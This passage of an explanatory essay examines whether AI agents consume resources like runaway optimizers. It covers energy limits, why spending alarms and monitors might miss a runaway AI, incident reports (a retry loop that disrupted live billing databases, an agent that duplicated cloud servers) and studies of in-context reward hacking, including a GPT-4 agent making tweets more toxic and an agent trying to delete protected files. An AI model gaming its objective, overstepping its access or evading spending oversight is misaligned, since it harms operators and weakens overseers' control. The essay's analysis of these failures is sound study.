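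New demand can raise or lower electricity prices. The IEA explains that it can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the cost of the same power stations and cables. Where supply is tight, new demand can make expensive construction necessary. Data centres are a particular risk because they are large, concentrated in a few places, and quicker to build than the power supplies they need.

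High prices also encourage companies to build more chip factories and power stations, which loosens the limits on chips and power over several years. But investors have to agree to fund the expansion. The IEA notes that data centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. An AI that relied on borrowed money would have to keep convincing lenders that it could repay them.

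### Fifteen doublings

Heat is the only one of these limits that suppliers can't raise. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, mentions speculation that releasing about 1% as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight might melt the polar ice caps. That would be 1.75×10¹⁵ watts, or about 3.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is close to the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

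Starting from 55 GW, data centres would reach this level after

log₂(1.75×10¹⁵ / 5.5×10¹⁰) ≈ 15 doublings

Each doubling requires as much new construction as everything built before it. The largest data centre now under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, or about 2 GW by the IEA's comparison. The five companies spent $400 billion in 2025, largely on data centres, and average demand grew by about 8 GW that year. This suggests a cost of about $50 billion per GW, but the estimate is very rough, partly because companies pay for a building before it starts using power.

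| Doubling | Average demand afterwards | New 2 GW data centres needed | Rough cost at 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 GW | 28 | $2.8 trillion |
| 3rd | 440 GW | 110 | $11 trillion |
| 6th | 3,500 GW | 890 | $89 trillion |
| 8th | 14,000 GW | 3,500 | $350 trillion |
| 10th | 57,000 GW | 14,000 | $1,400 trillion |
| 15th | 1.8 million GW | 450,000 | $45,000 trillion |

After the sixth doubling, data centres would use about as much electricity as the whole world uses today. That doubling alone would cost around three-quarters of the world's annual economic output. After the eighth, they would use more energy than Freitas's figure for all of humanity in 1998. Heat would not become the limit for another seven doublings, so the size of the economy would limit growth much sooner. An AI could exceed that economic limit only with an industry that expanded itself, using machines to build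 more mines, factories and power stations.

Such an industry could avoid most of the extra heat by running on solar power, but the panels would cover about half of all the land on Earth. A square metre of land receives 10 million joules of sunlight each day, and if panels capture a fifth of that, supplying 1.8 million GW takes about 78 million square kilometres. Spending more money wouldn't help much with either problem, unless it was used to move the equipment into space.

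Fifteen doublings take 66 years at 17% growth a year, and about 26 years at the 50% rate of AI-focused data centres. At one doubling a month, they would take 15 months, but nobody can build 28 of the world's largest data centres in a month. An AI can grow that quickly only while it is taking over existing chips.

### Consumption that people choose

Monthly doubling does happen on a smaller scale. On 5 October 2026, Emberson and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI reported this growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. They valued the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. They used breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at certain dates, so that slow growth early in the year doesn't hide faster growth later.

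OpenAI's figures show that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing about $150 a day in June, little change into July, and then a steep climb. His best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the monthly doubling was a one-time jump.

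But use had also grown quickly before that. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al.) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. By November 2026, top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of tokens a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

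None of this is runaway consumption. OpenAI says its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, and ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* says the company appears willing to pay for this. But the spending can't keep doubling every month for long, because $600 a day for each researcher would become about $2.5 million a day after a year.

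### Would anyone notice a runaway?

A simple spending alarm becomes much less useful when ordinary use grows quickly. If OpenAI had set one in June at $1,500 a day per researcher, ten times the median researcher's usage, it would have gone off for more than a tenth of researchers by August. A runaway loop costing $5,000 a day would have been 33 times the median in June, but by August the top tenth of researchers were deliberately spending more than that.

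The company's total bill is no better as a warning. If it doubles every month, it grows by about 2.3% a day, so a 2% increase from a new loop would look like a normal day's growth.

A better test compares the spending with the work it produces. An agent that fails to stop runs up a large bill without producing anything new. People have limited time to make this comparison, however. OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes to check each hour of agent work. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, according to The Rundown AI.

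An optimizer that maximizes without limit keeps producing results, so this test works less well for it. The manager would have to judge whether the latest improvement was worth its cost, which is harder than checking whether the agent did anything. That judgment is harder still when everyone's bills are rising and most of the extra spending seems to pay off.

An AI's expansion would be easier to detect if it built data centres than if it rented existing chips. An extra gigawatt would add less than 2% to the world's data centre demand and could go unnoticed in global figures, but the local grid operator would have to supply the power. In the United States, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, and the IEA tracks such projects by satellite. Renting existing chips would involve no construction, so the main evidence would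 be the AI's bills.

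## What runaway consumption have deployed AI agents shown?

So far, people have mostly discovered runaway AI agents from their bills. The best-documented cases each cost tens of thousands of dollars at most, far less than the losses in the paperclip story. They are still useful evidence of what real agents have done when nothing stopped them, and of whether those agents were maximizing without limit or simply failing to stop.

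### A missing value in a ledger

The most expensive of these cases comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A global financial company had assigned an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. According to Churchill's retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent came across a corrupted null value (the marker a database uses for missing data). It called a tool to format the record, and when the tool failed, it tried over and over to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to online services) and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

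That is about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. A language model usually takes longer than that per step, so each attempt probably triggered several calls. The agent, which had permission to change the company's billing databases directly, also disrupted live transactions before anyone caught it.

Retrying is often sensible. If a busy network makes a tool fail half the time, ten attempts in a row will all fail only about one time in a thousand. Retrying doesn't help when a record is corrupted, because the record causes the same failure every time.

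An agent that doesn't know whether a fault is temporary or permanent can learn from its failed attempts. Suppose it is initially 90% sure that the fault is temporary, and that each attempt has an even chance of getting past a temporary fault. After five failures, the chance that the fault is temporary has fallen to 22%, and after ten it is below 1%. At $3.30 an attempt, an eleventh try makes sense only if correcting the record is worth more than about $760, and a twenty-first only if it is worth more than about $770,000.

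An optimizer whose objective included even a small part of the bill would therefore have given up very quickly. One whose objective left out the bill would have had no reason to economize, but if it were competent, it would still have looked for something more likely to work, such as asking an accountant. The thousands of failed calls look much more like the result of a faulty loop than of a clever plan.

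### Longer histories cost more

An agent's later steps can also use many more tokens than its early ones. A language model doesn't retain its earlier steps, so the surrounding software sends it the whole history each time it has to act, and that history grows with every step. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, an investigation by the software company Relux Works of its own agents, describes a job's usage as the number of steps multiplied by the size of this history.

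Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first turn reads 2,000, the second 4,000 and the third 6,000. After *n* turns, the model has read

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. That is about 10 million after 100 turns and about 1 billion after 1,000. Ten times as many turns therefore cost a hundred times as much. At $2 per million tokens, the bill goes from about $20 to about $2,000.

Providers reduce this cost by *caching*, or storing the calculations for the part of the history that hasn't changed. According to Relux Works, OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal price for cached input. If everything except the newest 2,000 tokens comes from the cache, the two bills fall to about $2.40 and $204. The longer job still costs around 86 times as much as the shorter one.

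Shortening the history helps in a different way, by limiting what each turn can cost. If the software never sends more than 200,000 tokens at once, 1,000 turns read about 190 million tokens instead of a billion. From the hundredth turn onwards, every turn costs the same, so the bill grows at a steady rate, though a loop can still make it large.

### Paying to wait

Relux Works found an expensive example of runaway consumption in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One of the company's agents had given work to several others and had nothing to do until they finished. An agent in this position can ask to be notified when the work is done, and it takes no steps and uses no tokens until then. It can also *poll*, which means checking repeatedly.

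The agent was running in Codex's goal mode, which restarts a model 0.03 seconds after every turn. Goal mode counted the agent as waiting only if it had checked on a running process. Only one model had a tool for pausing, and Relux Works was using a different one. So the agent checked on the others, finished its turn, and had to check again.

In 48 minutes, goal mode restarted the model 173 times, about once every 17 seconds. Each time, the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens, for a total of between 21 million and 81 million. The loop ended when the model's provider began refusing its requests.

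In Relux Works' records, an hour of waiting used between 83 million and 188 million input tokens. The company estimates that half a million could have been enough. It examined 3,808 sessions from July to September 2026 and found that the 52 in goal mode had used half of the 59.2 billion input tokens. Sessions in goal mode averaged about 570 million tokens each, compared with 8 million for the others. Some of this difference may have been useful work, since people have more reason to choose goal mode for long jobs.

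Caching would have made these tokens much cheaper at API prices, because 97.8% of the input came from the cache. But Relux Works had a $200 subscription with a weekly limit, which it used up 15 times over the summer, typically within about a day of the start of the week.

Two agents also got caught in a conversation loop during a 14-day experiment that Galileo Research (2026) summarizes. If each agent answers every message it receives, the conversation never ends, even when every reply is reasonable.

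### Agents that start other agents

Many agents can hand part of a task to a new agent, and the number of agents can grow very quickly if the new ones can do the same. Suppose one agent starts five helpers, each helper starts five more, and this continues until there are four levels below the first agent. The total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

agents. Four-fifths of them are at the bottom level, and one more level would bring the total to 3,906. If each agent started two helpers instead of five, four levels would contain only 31 agents in all.

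A spending limit on each agent does little to control the total when agents can start helpers of their own. With a limit of $10 each, 781 agents could spend $7,810 without any of them exceeding it. Each agent deals with only five helpers, so it may not detect a problem. Stopping the first agent may not end the spending unless the software passes the order to the rest.

In the Relux Works case, the waste came from one agent waiting for the helpers it had delegated work to, and there is no sign that the helpers multiplied. The evidence that recursive delegation has made costs run out of control in practice is much weaker than the evidence for retrying and polling, although it is an obvious way for this to happen.

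### Five servers for a hobby network

On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the kinds of systems the internet depends on. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's access to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire.

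To build the index, the agent planned to scan DN42, which means sending messages to its addresses to see which services reply. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second with "redundancy and fail-over capacity". One of these servers had a fast enough connection for that, and people who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

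The agent then made the problem much worse by repeatedly applying a template it had written to describe its equipment. AWS uses such files to set up servers automatically, and each time it created another copy of everything. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, says the agent reapplied the template whenever it ran into errors, and that the duplicates accounted for most of the bill.

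Unlike repeated API calls, rented servers keep costing money while the agent does nothing. Suppose one set of servers costs $10 an hour, or $240 a day. If the agent adds another set every hour and never removes any, the servers will cost $3,000 on the first day and almost $9,000 on the second.

The operator shut the agent down after about a day. AWS billed them $6,531.30, enough to rent the $5 server for more than a century, but later reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ reports that Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and that the operator noticed the cost only when their card was charged. Some DN42 members had also tried to mislead the agent and trap it in useless text, which may have added to the cost.

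This delay did less damage than it could have, because the agent was spending only about $4.50 a minute. The accounting agent was spending more than $800 a minute. At that rate, a day would have cost at least $1.2 million.

Cross's description of the DN42 agent as resisting shutdown is misleading, because the people it ignored were strangers in a chat channel with no authority over it. Lan Tian reports that the operator turned the agent off. The agent had also earlier declined to write code in DN42's records without its operator's permission. It consumed far too much, but this is not good evidence of power-seeking.

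### Maximizing or failing to stop?

One way to classify these cases is by whether the extra resources still advanced the goal, as in maximizing without limit, or achieved almost nothing, as in failing to stop. The DN42 case has two parts, because the agent first chose servers that were too large and then duplicated them by mistake.

| Case | What the extra spending achieved | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
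| Accounting agent | No apparent progress on the faulty record | Failing to stop |
| Codex agent waiting for helpers | Almost nothing that a notification wouldn't have provided | Failing to stop |
| DN42 agent's five large servers | More speed and reliability than the job needed | Closest to maximizing without limit |
| DN42 agent's duplicate servers | Nothing that the plan called for | Failing to stop |
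| OpenClaw team's $1.3 million in 30 days | Work that the team wanted | Spending that the user wants |

Attackers can also cause heavy consumption by stealing credentials or tricking an agent into making needless tool calls. In one case of stolen credentials, InfoQ reports that a three-person agency was charged $14,000 in one day. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) says that needless tool calls can multiply the cost of a request by up to 658.

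The five large servers in the table would have helped with the scan, but the agent apparently gave little or no weight to their price. The delivery planner similarly burned 150 extra litres of diesel to save a minute.

But an optimizer with no stopping point could have gone much further. DN42's newer addresses come from a block of 2¹²⁰ possibilities. At 20 gigabits per second, the agent could check at most about 30 million a second, so checking them all would take more than 10²¹ years. If its objective had been to check as many as possible, another server would always have helped, but it settled on five. The duplicates came later, and nothing suggests that they were meant to add speed.

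The choice may also have a more ordinary explanation. Large companies often pay for spare servers so that their services survive a breakdown, and a language model trained on many descriptions of such systems might copy the design for a job that doesn't need it. Researchers can't tell from a single decision which explanation is right. Controlled tests are more useful because researchers can change the objective or the price and see whether the agent's choices change.

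InfoQ reports that the DN42 operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". This is reasonable for the duplicate servers, since a better agent would probably notice that they already existed. It would probably also stop retrying the faulty record and ask for help. Greater ability helps less when an agent really is maximizing something with no upper limit, because a more capable agent will find more ways to get results by spending money.

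Failing to stop is also easier to contain. An agent stuck in a loop spends the resources it can already reach and, unlike a maximizer, has no reason to look for more when they run out. The accounting agent could do so much damage because people had given it expensive services and write access to live databases. Such a loop ends when the money or quota runs out, unless someone has set the account to refill automatically.

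The incidents show that people give agents access to costly resources without an effective stopping point, and that an agent can then spend thousands of times what a task is worth. But they provide very little evidence that deployed agents seek ever more resources because a goal rewards it.

### How incidents come to light

The three main cases became public in different ways. Lan Tian wrote about the DN42 agent after it had appeared in a community of network enthusiasts and caused a day of arguments. Relux Works' investigation of its own agents began with a small programming bug. Mandiant's report described the accounting case without naming the company, and the case then became the headline of a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). The public might never have heard of the same fault at a company that didn't work with Mandiant.

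AI developers disclose some incidents themselves. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) discusses unintended behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported, and the difficulties it creates for finance chiefs. But developers can report only what they notice, and they can usually choose what to publish.

Details also change as people repeat a story. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, describes four agents that entered an endless retry loop in November 2025. BriefGlance's *When AI Goes Rogue* gives the same cost and duration but mentions only one agent. The two accounts probably describe the same incident, which may have happened, but they can't both be right about the number of agents. Even in the well-documented DN42 case, Cross names Lan Tian as the operator, while Lan Tian's own account names someone called JertLinc.

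Collections of incidents don't clearly separate runaway spending from other damage and costs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but it covers all kinds of damage and doesn't show how many cases involved runaway spending. Cyera also sells products for securing AI systems. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, says that OpenClaw's continuous operation led to unexpected costs for users in China. Their agents may have got stuck, or they may have worked normally for owners who hadn't realized how much a day of work would cost.

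None of these counts gives a rate, because nobody has a matching count of the times agents ran without trouble. If 188 incidents came from 100,000 runs, about one run in 530 went wrong, compared with about one in 5 million if they came from a billion runs. Surveys of companies have a similar weakness. Cross mentions a Cloud Security Alliance report in which most companies using AI agents had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the past year, but a company running ten agents and one running a million would each count once.

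Small losses are especially easy to miss. Few people will investigate an agent that wastes $5 overnight, though a million such agents would waste $5 million. Subscribers may not see a cost at all. Relux Works says many people on the social network X complain that their weekly Codex allowance disappears in a day and don't know why. Some of them may have agents that are polling, and others may be doing a lot of work.

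Cases of maximizing are probably also underreported. An agent that spends $50,000 and achieves nothing has obviously failed, but if it does a job well for twice what the job is worth, the owner may just pay the bill. If the DN42 agent had rented its five servers once, finished the scan in an hour and shut them down, the servers would have been just as oversized. But its operator would have had an index of the network and a much smaller charge, and Lan Tian would not have had a $6,531 bill to write about.

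## Do language models behave like runaway optimizers in controlled tests?

A single incident like the DN42 scan is hard to interpret, but researchers can use controlled tests to check for two signs of the runaway optimizer that the theory describes. The optimizer's excessive consumption should raise its score on its stated objective, and it should harm something that the objective omits or undervalues.

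### Two small models and four simple games

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised February 2026) tested whether language models start to behave like the paperclip maximizer when a task goes on for a long time. The models played four text-only games. At each step, the model saw the current state and all earlier steps, answered with one or two whole numbers, and received a reward. Each model played each game 10 times, for 100 steps each time.

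| Game | What good play requires | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable harvest | Taking a steady amount of potatoes and leaving enough to regrow | GPT-4o mini took too few and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many, but neither emptied the field |
| One target | Keeping a level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Doing the same for two independent levels | Both often pushed one level far above its target |
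| Two goals with diminishing rewards | Dividing 10 units a step between the goals so that their totals stay balanced | Both often gave everything to one goal |

The two models are small and date from 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that averages would hide the failures, which start at different steps and favour different goals in different games. That justifies not averaging the levels, but they could still have counted the games that went wrong. Their file of GPT-4o mini's failures with two targets has at least nine sheets, apparently one per game, so nearly all ten games may have gone wrong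 in some way.

Even an exact count would leave the failure rate very uncertain. If five of ten games had failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### A surplus of 10,978

In the game with two targets, the model should keep levels A and B both near 100. It can raise a level by consuming an unlimited resource, but it can lower a level only by waiting for random changes to bring it down.

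In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for the first few steps. By step 30, level B was 301 above its target. The model then consumed 15 units for B, then 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325. Level B finished 10,978 above its target, while level A stayed within 10 of its own in every step the paper reproduces.

Other games went wrong less dramatically. In one, the model settled into consuming 5 units for B at almost every step. In another, its consumption for B rose and fell, including a run from 10 down to 3 while B was more than 200 above its target.

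In one run of the game with diminishing rewards, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, and eventually gave all 10 units to the first goal at every step. It finished with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the second. If the rewards were logarithmic, one more unit would have added seven times as much reward if it had gone to the second goal instead of the first. Both models did notably better when the instructions said that balancing the goals was beneficial, but even then GPT-4o mini once went from an even split to 0 and 10 in six steps and stayed there.

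These failures resemble runaway optimization but lack its two signs. The rewards covered both levels and both goals, so the objective included everything that was harmed, and the excess lowered the score. Pihlakas (2025) points out in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards became negative and the model ignored them. An agent that was good at maximizing its reward would have stopped consuming.

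### Copying earlier moves

The models might have been maximizing something simpler than the reward, such as the size of level B. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on unlimited maximization when uncertain, because more is usually better in reinforcement learning.

They also suggest that developers may train models on a simple sum of different rewards, without the diminishing returns that favour balance. A model trained this way might lose no reward by giving all 10 units to one goal. This could explain the failure with two goals, but not the one with two targets, where overshooting reduces the reward however the rewards are combined. Their third suggestion is that long repetition changes a model's internal state, somewhat as stress or boredom affects people.

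The main rival explanation is that the models were copying their own earlier actions. A language model learns to continue patterns in text, and a long list of its own actions is a pattern. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) shows how this can resemble optimization. When researchers listed several attempts at a simple task in order of increasing reward, a model could continue the series with a successful attempt of its own, though it had more trouble with harder tasks.

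The details of the 10,978 game fit copying better than maximizing. A model maximizing level B could have requested a million units at once, because the supply was unlimited. The tested model instead added 5 to its previous amount. It consumed 75 and then 80 units for B, used one step to top up level A, and then returned to B with 85.

Some of the other patterns don't maximize anything. In one harvest game, GPT-4o mini kept taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation while the field was full. The field recovered completely even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken at least 4 every time.

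Copying alone doesn't explain everything. In every step the paper reproduces from the ninth step of the 10,978 game onward, the model fed level A when A was below its target and fed B when it wasn't, so it was still responding correctly to A. It may have come to treat each step as a choice between feeding A and feeding B, without the option of feeding neither. The game with only one target has no such choice, which might be why it caused so little trouble.

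The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the copying explanation, but says it is still an open question why the failure happens only with several objectives.

A small, constant chance of error at each step would produce late failures, as would the drift that Pihlakas and Kuriakose also infer from the late start of many failures. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on longer and shorter tasks and found that success falls geometrically with the number of steps. The paper projects a success rate of 24% for tasks of 100 steps. That corresponds to 98.6% reliability at each step, at which half of all attempts would have gone wrong by step 49. A constant error rate could therefore explain a first serious mistake at step 42, as in one of the *BioBlue* games.

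The models usually didn't recover from a mistake. A simple possible explanation is that they copy their earlier steps, so a mistake that stays in the history becomes an example for the next step.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The current state contains everything a model needs to choose the best action in these games. Researchers could therefore hide the history without making the task any harder. Pihlakas proposed this in June 2025, along with shortening the history and inserting runaway actions into it. These were plans, without results. Together with an offer of an enormous amount in a single step, such changes would lead to quite different behaviour under the two explanations:

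| Change to the game with two targets | If the model copies its earlier actions | If the model maximizes one level |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the current state | It mostly stops overshooting | It keeps overshooting |
| Add an invented history in which consumption falls by 5 each step | Its consumption keeps falling | Its consumption rises |
| Offer a million units in one step | It continues its existing sequence | It accepts |

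Pihlakas cautions that a model that sees only an extremely high level might infer that consumption is already running away, and add to it. Researchers could avoid this by starting every game near the targets and hiding the history throughout. If consumption still escalated, copying from the history could not be the cause.

### Accuracy that nobody asked for

In *BioBlue*, consuming too much reduced the reward directly. A more realistic test would give an agent a useful job and penalize it for the resources it used. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this with physics simulations, where a finer grid usually gives a more accurate answer but needs far more computing.

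The study tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model's main goal was to reach a required accuracy, but it was also told to keep the total cost low. In the version with repeated attempts, the model could try up to 10 settings and saw the accumulated cost after each one.

In one fluid simulation, the model's first attempt met the requirement with 2.7 million calculations, counting only the main ones. The model then doubled the resolution five times. The final simulation failed, and the total had reached 40.6 billion calculations, about 15,000 times as many as the first attempt used. The measured error had stopped improving after the third attempt, so more than 99% of the computing was wasted even if the goal had been to maximize accuracy.

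After the first success, the model had nothing left to achieve. Further attempts could only add to the total cost, which it had been told to keep low. Its failure to stop can't be the result of an omitted variable, because the objective included the cost.

The wording of the instructions may have contributed. Cao and colleagues reproduce the instructions for a similar task, which tell the model to find "the optimal parameter" and to start with a coarse setting and gradually refine it. A model could easily read this as a request to continue after the first success. Rewording the instructions in 25 ways changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average results only slightly, but the rewordings described the same procedure.

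The extreme case comes from a single run, and the averages are much less alarming. When the models succeeded through repeated attempts, they typically used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a simple program that tried settings in order. Asking GPT-5 to reason for longer made no significant difference overall.

The models also sometimes stopped too early. One accepted a heat simulation after only one iteration. Another tried eight grid settings and then stopped, claiming that an error of 0.000307 met a limit of 0.0003. An agent maximizing accuracy would have continued in both cases.

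Some of the excess computing probably came from not knowing how much a setting would require. Cao and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples of earlier simulations before its first attempt. The examples improved its success rate by similar amounts whether or not they showed how much computing those simulations used, but the model used computing much more efficiently only when they did. This suggests that it was not indifferent to how much computing it used.

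### Loops in long research tasks

More recent models also fail to stop, though less often when they are doing well. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 20 tasks in computational biology. In each task, an agent had to reproduce a published study's analyses from its raw data. The average attempt took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525.

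Another language model read the records of all 260 attempts and labelled what had gone wrong. Retry loops were about 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring group as across all attempts, and none of the 65 best attempts had one. If the lowest-scoring group also contained 65 attempts, it accounted for slightly more than half of the loops.

Stopping too early was almost as characteristic of poor attempts. It was about twice as common in the lowest group as overall, and happened in only one of the 65 best attempts. The weakest attempts therefore showed poor judgement about when to stop, whether too early or too late, rather than a general tendency to consume more.

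These figures don't show that loops cause low scores. A damaged file could trap an agent in a loop and also make the analysis impossible, as the corrupted record did to the accounting agent. The labels also came from a language model, which may have missed some loops or labelled sensible retries as loops.

Heavy consumption didn't reliably lead to better results either. Models with an average score of at least 0.40 used between 28 million and 179 million tokens per task, while the others used between 8 million and 285 million. The benchmark's score didn't penalize token use, so a competent maximizer would have had a reason to use more tokens wherever they helped, but an agent repeating the same failed step gains nothing from them.

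### Improving one thing and worsening another

The clearest laboratory evidence for omitted variables comes from experiments on *in-context reward hacking*, in which an agent uses feedback from each attempt to do better on one measure and makes something else worse. Its developers don't retrain it during this process.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define this with two scores, one for how helpful the agent's actions are (R_h) and one for how safe they are (R_s). In-context reward hacking has occurred by round *t* if

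R_h(t) > R_h(1) and R_s(t) < R_s(1)

Pan and others published the original experiments in 2024. In one, GPT-4 ran a Twitter account to increase engagement, and its tweets became more toxic as it revised them. In another, an agent using GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

The tweet experiment fits the theory well. The agent's objective was engagement, and toxicity was a side effect that was not part of the objective. If the angriest version of a tweet attracts the most replies, the agent had a reason to sacrifice politeness, just as the factory had a reason to take the town's water.

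Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four models. Toxicity tended to rise over successive rounds in 76% of runs with GPT-4, 85% with Llama 3.1 405B, and 55% with GPT-3.5. Random drift would have produced a rise in about half.

They then tested a way to prevent this. Before starting, the model lists three to five safety constraints specific to the task, which become part of its objective. It then generates several answers, combines and alters them, and chooses one that is safe and effective. If every candidate breaks the constraints, the system stops.

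With this method, toxicity rose in only 37% of GPT-4's runs. In separate simulated tasks, where agents could cause harms like financial losses or privacy leaks, GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7%. Its helpfulness rating fell slightly, from 7.57 to 7.28.

In the most informative test, using the constraints without the search for better answers reduced the share of GPT-4's runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 42%. The model and task were the same, but the objective now included some of what it had previously left out. This drop is what one would expect if the omissions were causing the harm.

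The test is imperfect because the instructions also told the model to act as a safety expert, which could have made it more cautious about everything. The full method also used a toxicity score to choose among the tweets, so its result partly reflects optimization of the quantity that the researchers wanted to reduce. All four models were old by 2026.

### Which results support the theory?

The experiments look quite different when compared by the two signs of a runaway optimizer:

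| Result | Did the objective leave out what suffered? | Did the excess improve the score? |
|---|---|---|
| *BioBlue*, two targets | No, it included both levels | No, the rewards became negative |
| *BioBlue*, two goals | No, it included both goals | Less than balanced consumption would have |
| *SimulCost*, repeated refinement | No, it included the cost | No, the requirement was already met |
| *BixBench3*, retry loops | Yes, the score ignored cost | Apparently not, since loops were most common in poor attempts |
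| Tweets written for engagement | Yes, it ignored toxicity | Yes, engagement rose |

Only the tweet experiment has both signs. It supports the claim that optimizing an incomplete objective can damage what the objective omits, but it doesn't show runaway resource consumption, because a toxic tweet takes no more electricity to generate than a polite one. The retry loops and the repeated refinement did consume extra resources, but they are ordinary failures to stop. The behavior in *BioBlue* looks most like runaway consumption, although its agents were doing badly at their stated objective.

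A direct test would give an agent a task in which extra computing always improves the score a little, and vary only whether the objective penalizes computing use. If the agent used far more computing without the penalty, and kept finding useful ways to use it, the result would support the theory for resources as well. If it used about the same amount either way, habits from training would explain its behavior better than the objective would.

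## Can an objective be written so that the optimizer stops?

If an objective lacks a stopping point, developers can try to write one in. They can penalize resource use or changes to the world, restrict the optimizer to ordinary actions, or ask for a moderate amount of something instead of as much as possible. Each of these designs prevents some kinds of runaway consumption but not others.

### Resource prices

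The simplest design subtracts a price for each resource:

score = value of the result − p₁r₁ − p₂r₂ − …

Here r₁ is the amount of the first resource that the optimizer uses, and p₁ is its price per unit. As in the search for a proof, the optimizer stops using a resource when one more unit would add less than its price.

Any resource missing from the list carries no penalty. Suppose the delivery planner can save a minute per parcel either by burning 150 more litres of diesel or by making drivers work through lunch, and doing both saves no more time than doing one. Without penalties, the two options score equally. If the company then penalizes diesel use but not missed lunch breaks, the planner saves the diesel by cancelling the breaks every time.

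*CoRe* (2026) describes a real gap of this kind, in a language model that rewrites search queries for a video service. The service cut off each query at a maximum length, and the reward depended only on the part that remained. The model could write far past that length without losing any reward, until the developers added a separate penalty for reaching the limit.

Consumption can also move from one part of a model's output to another. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models trained with the separate thinking step switched off. As the models became more accurate, their answers grew longer and more like the missing thinking. Penalizing only thinking tokens might have the same effect.

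### Training models to use less

Developers already train language models with a penalty for each token used. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that ordinary training often rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 2,000 tokens or 50. A per-token penalty encourages shorter responses, but it also encourages the model to accept more wrong answers.

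*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a clear example. A small model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 training steps, its average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the objective's own measure, this was an improvement:

0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 ≈ 0.15

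0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 ≈ 0.21

The penalty for using 200 tokens equaled the reward for a correct answer. With any penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the longer answers would have scored higher.

*ExpThink* (2026) compared penalties of different strengths for long answers. When long correct answers received no reward, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to 43.6%. A moderate penalty gave 82.2%, with answers averaging 1,417 tokens. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 percentage points but made answers over 50% longer.

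The best length penalty also varies between questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. Applying length rewards directly sometimes made answers longer or made the model repeat itself.

Agents need penalties for tool calls as well as tokens. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools, and judged that 68% of the tool calls could have been removed. Most of this excess therefore looks more like agents failing to stop than like agents maximizing.

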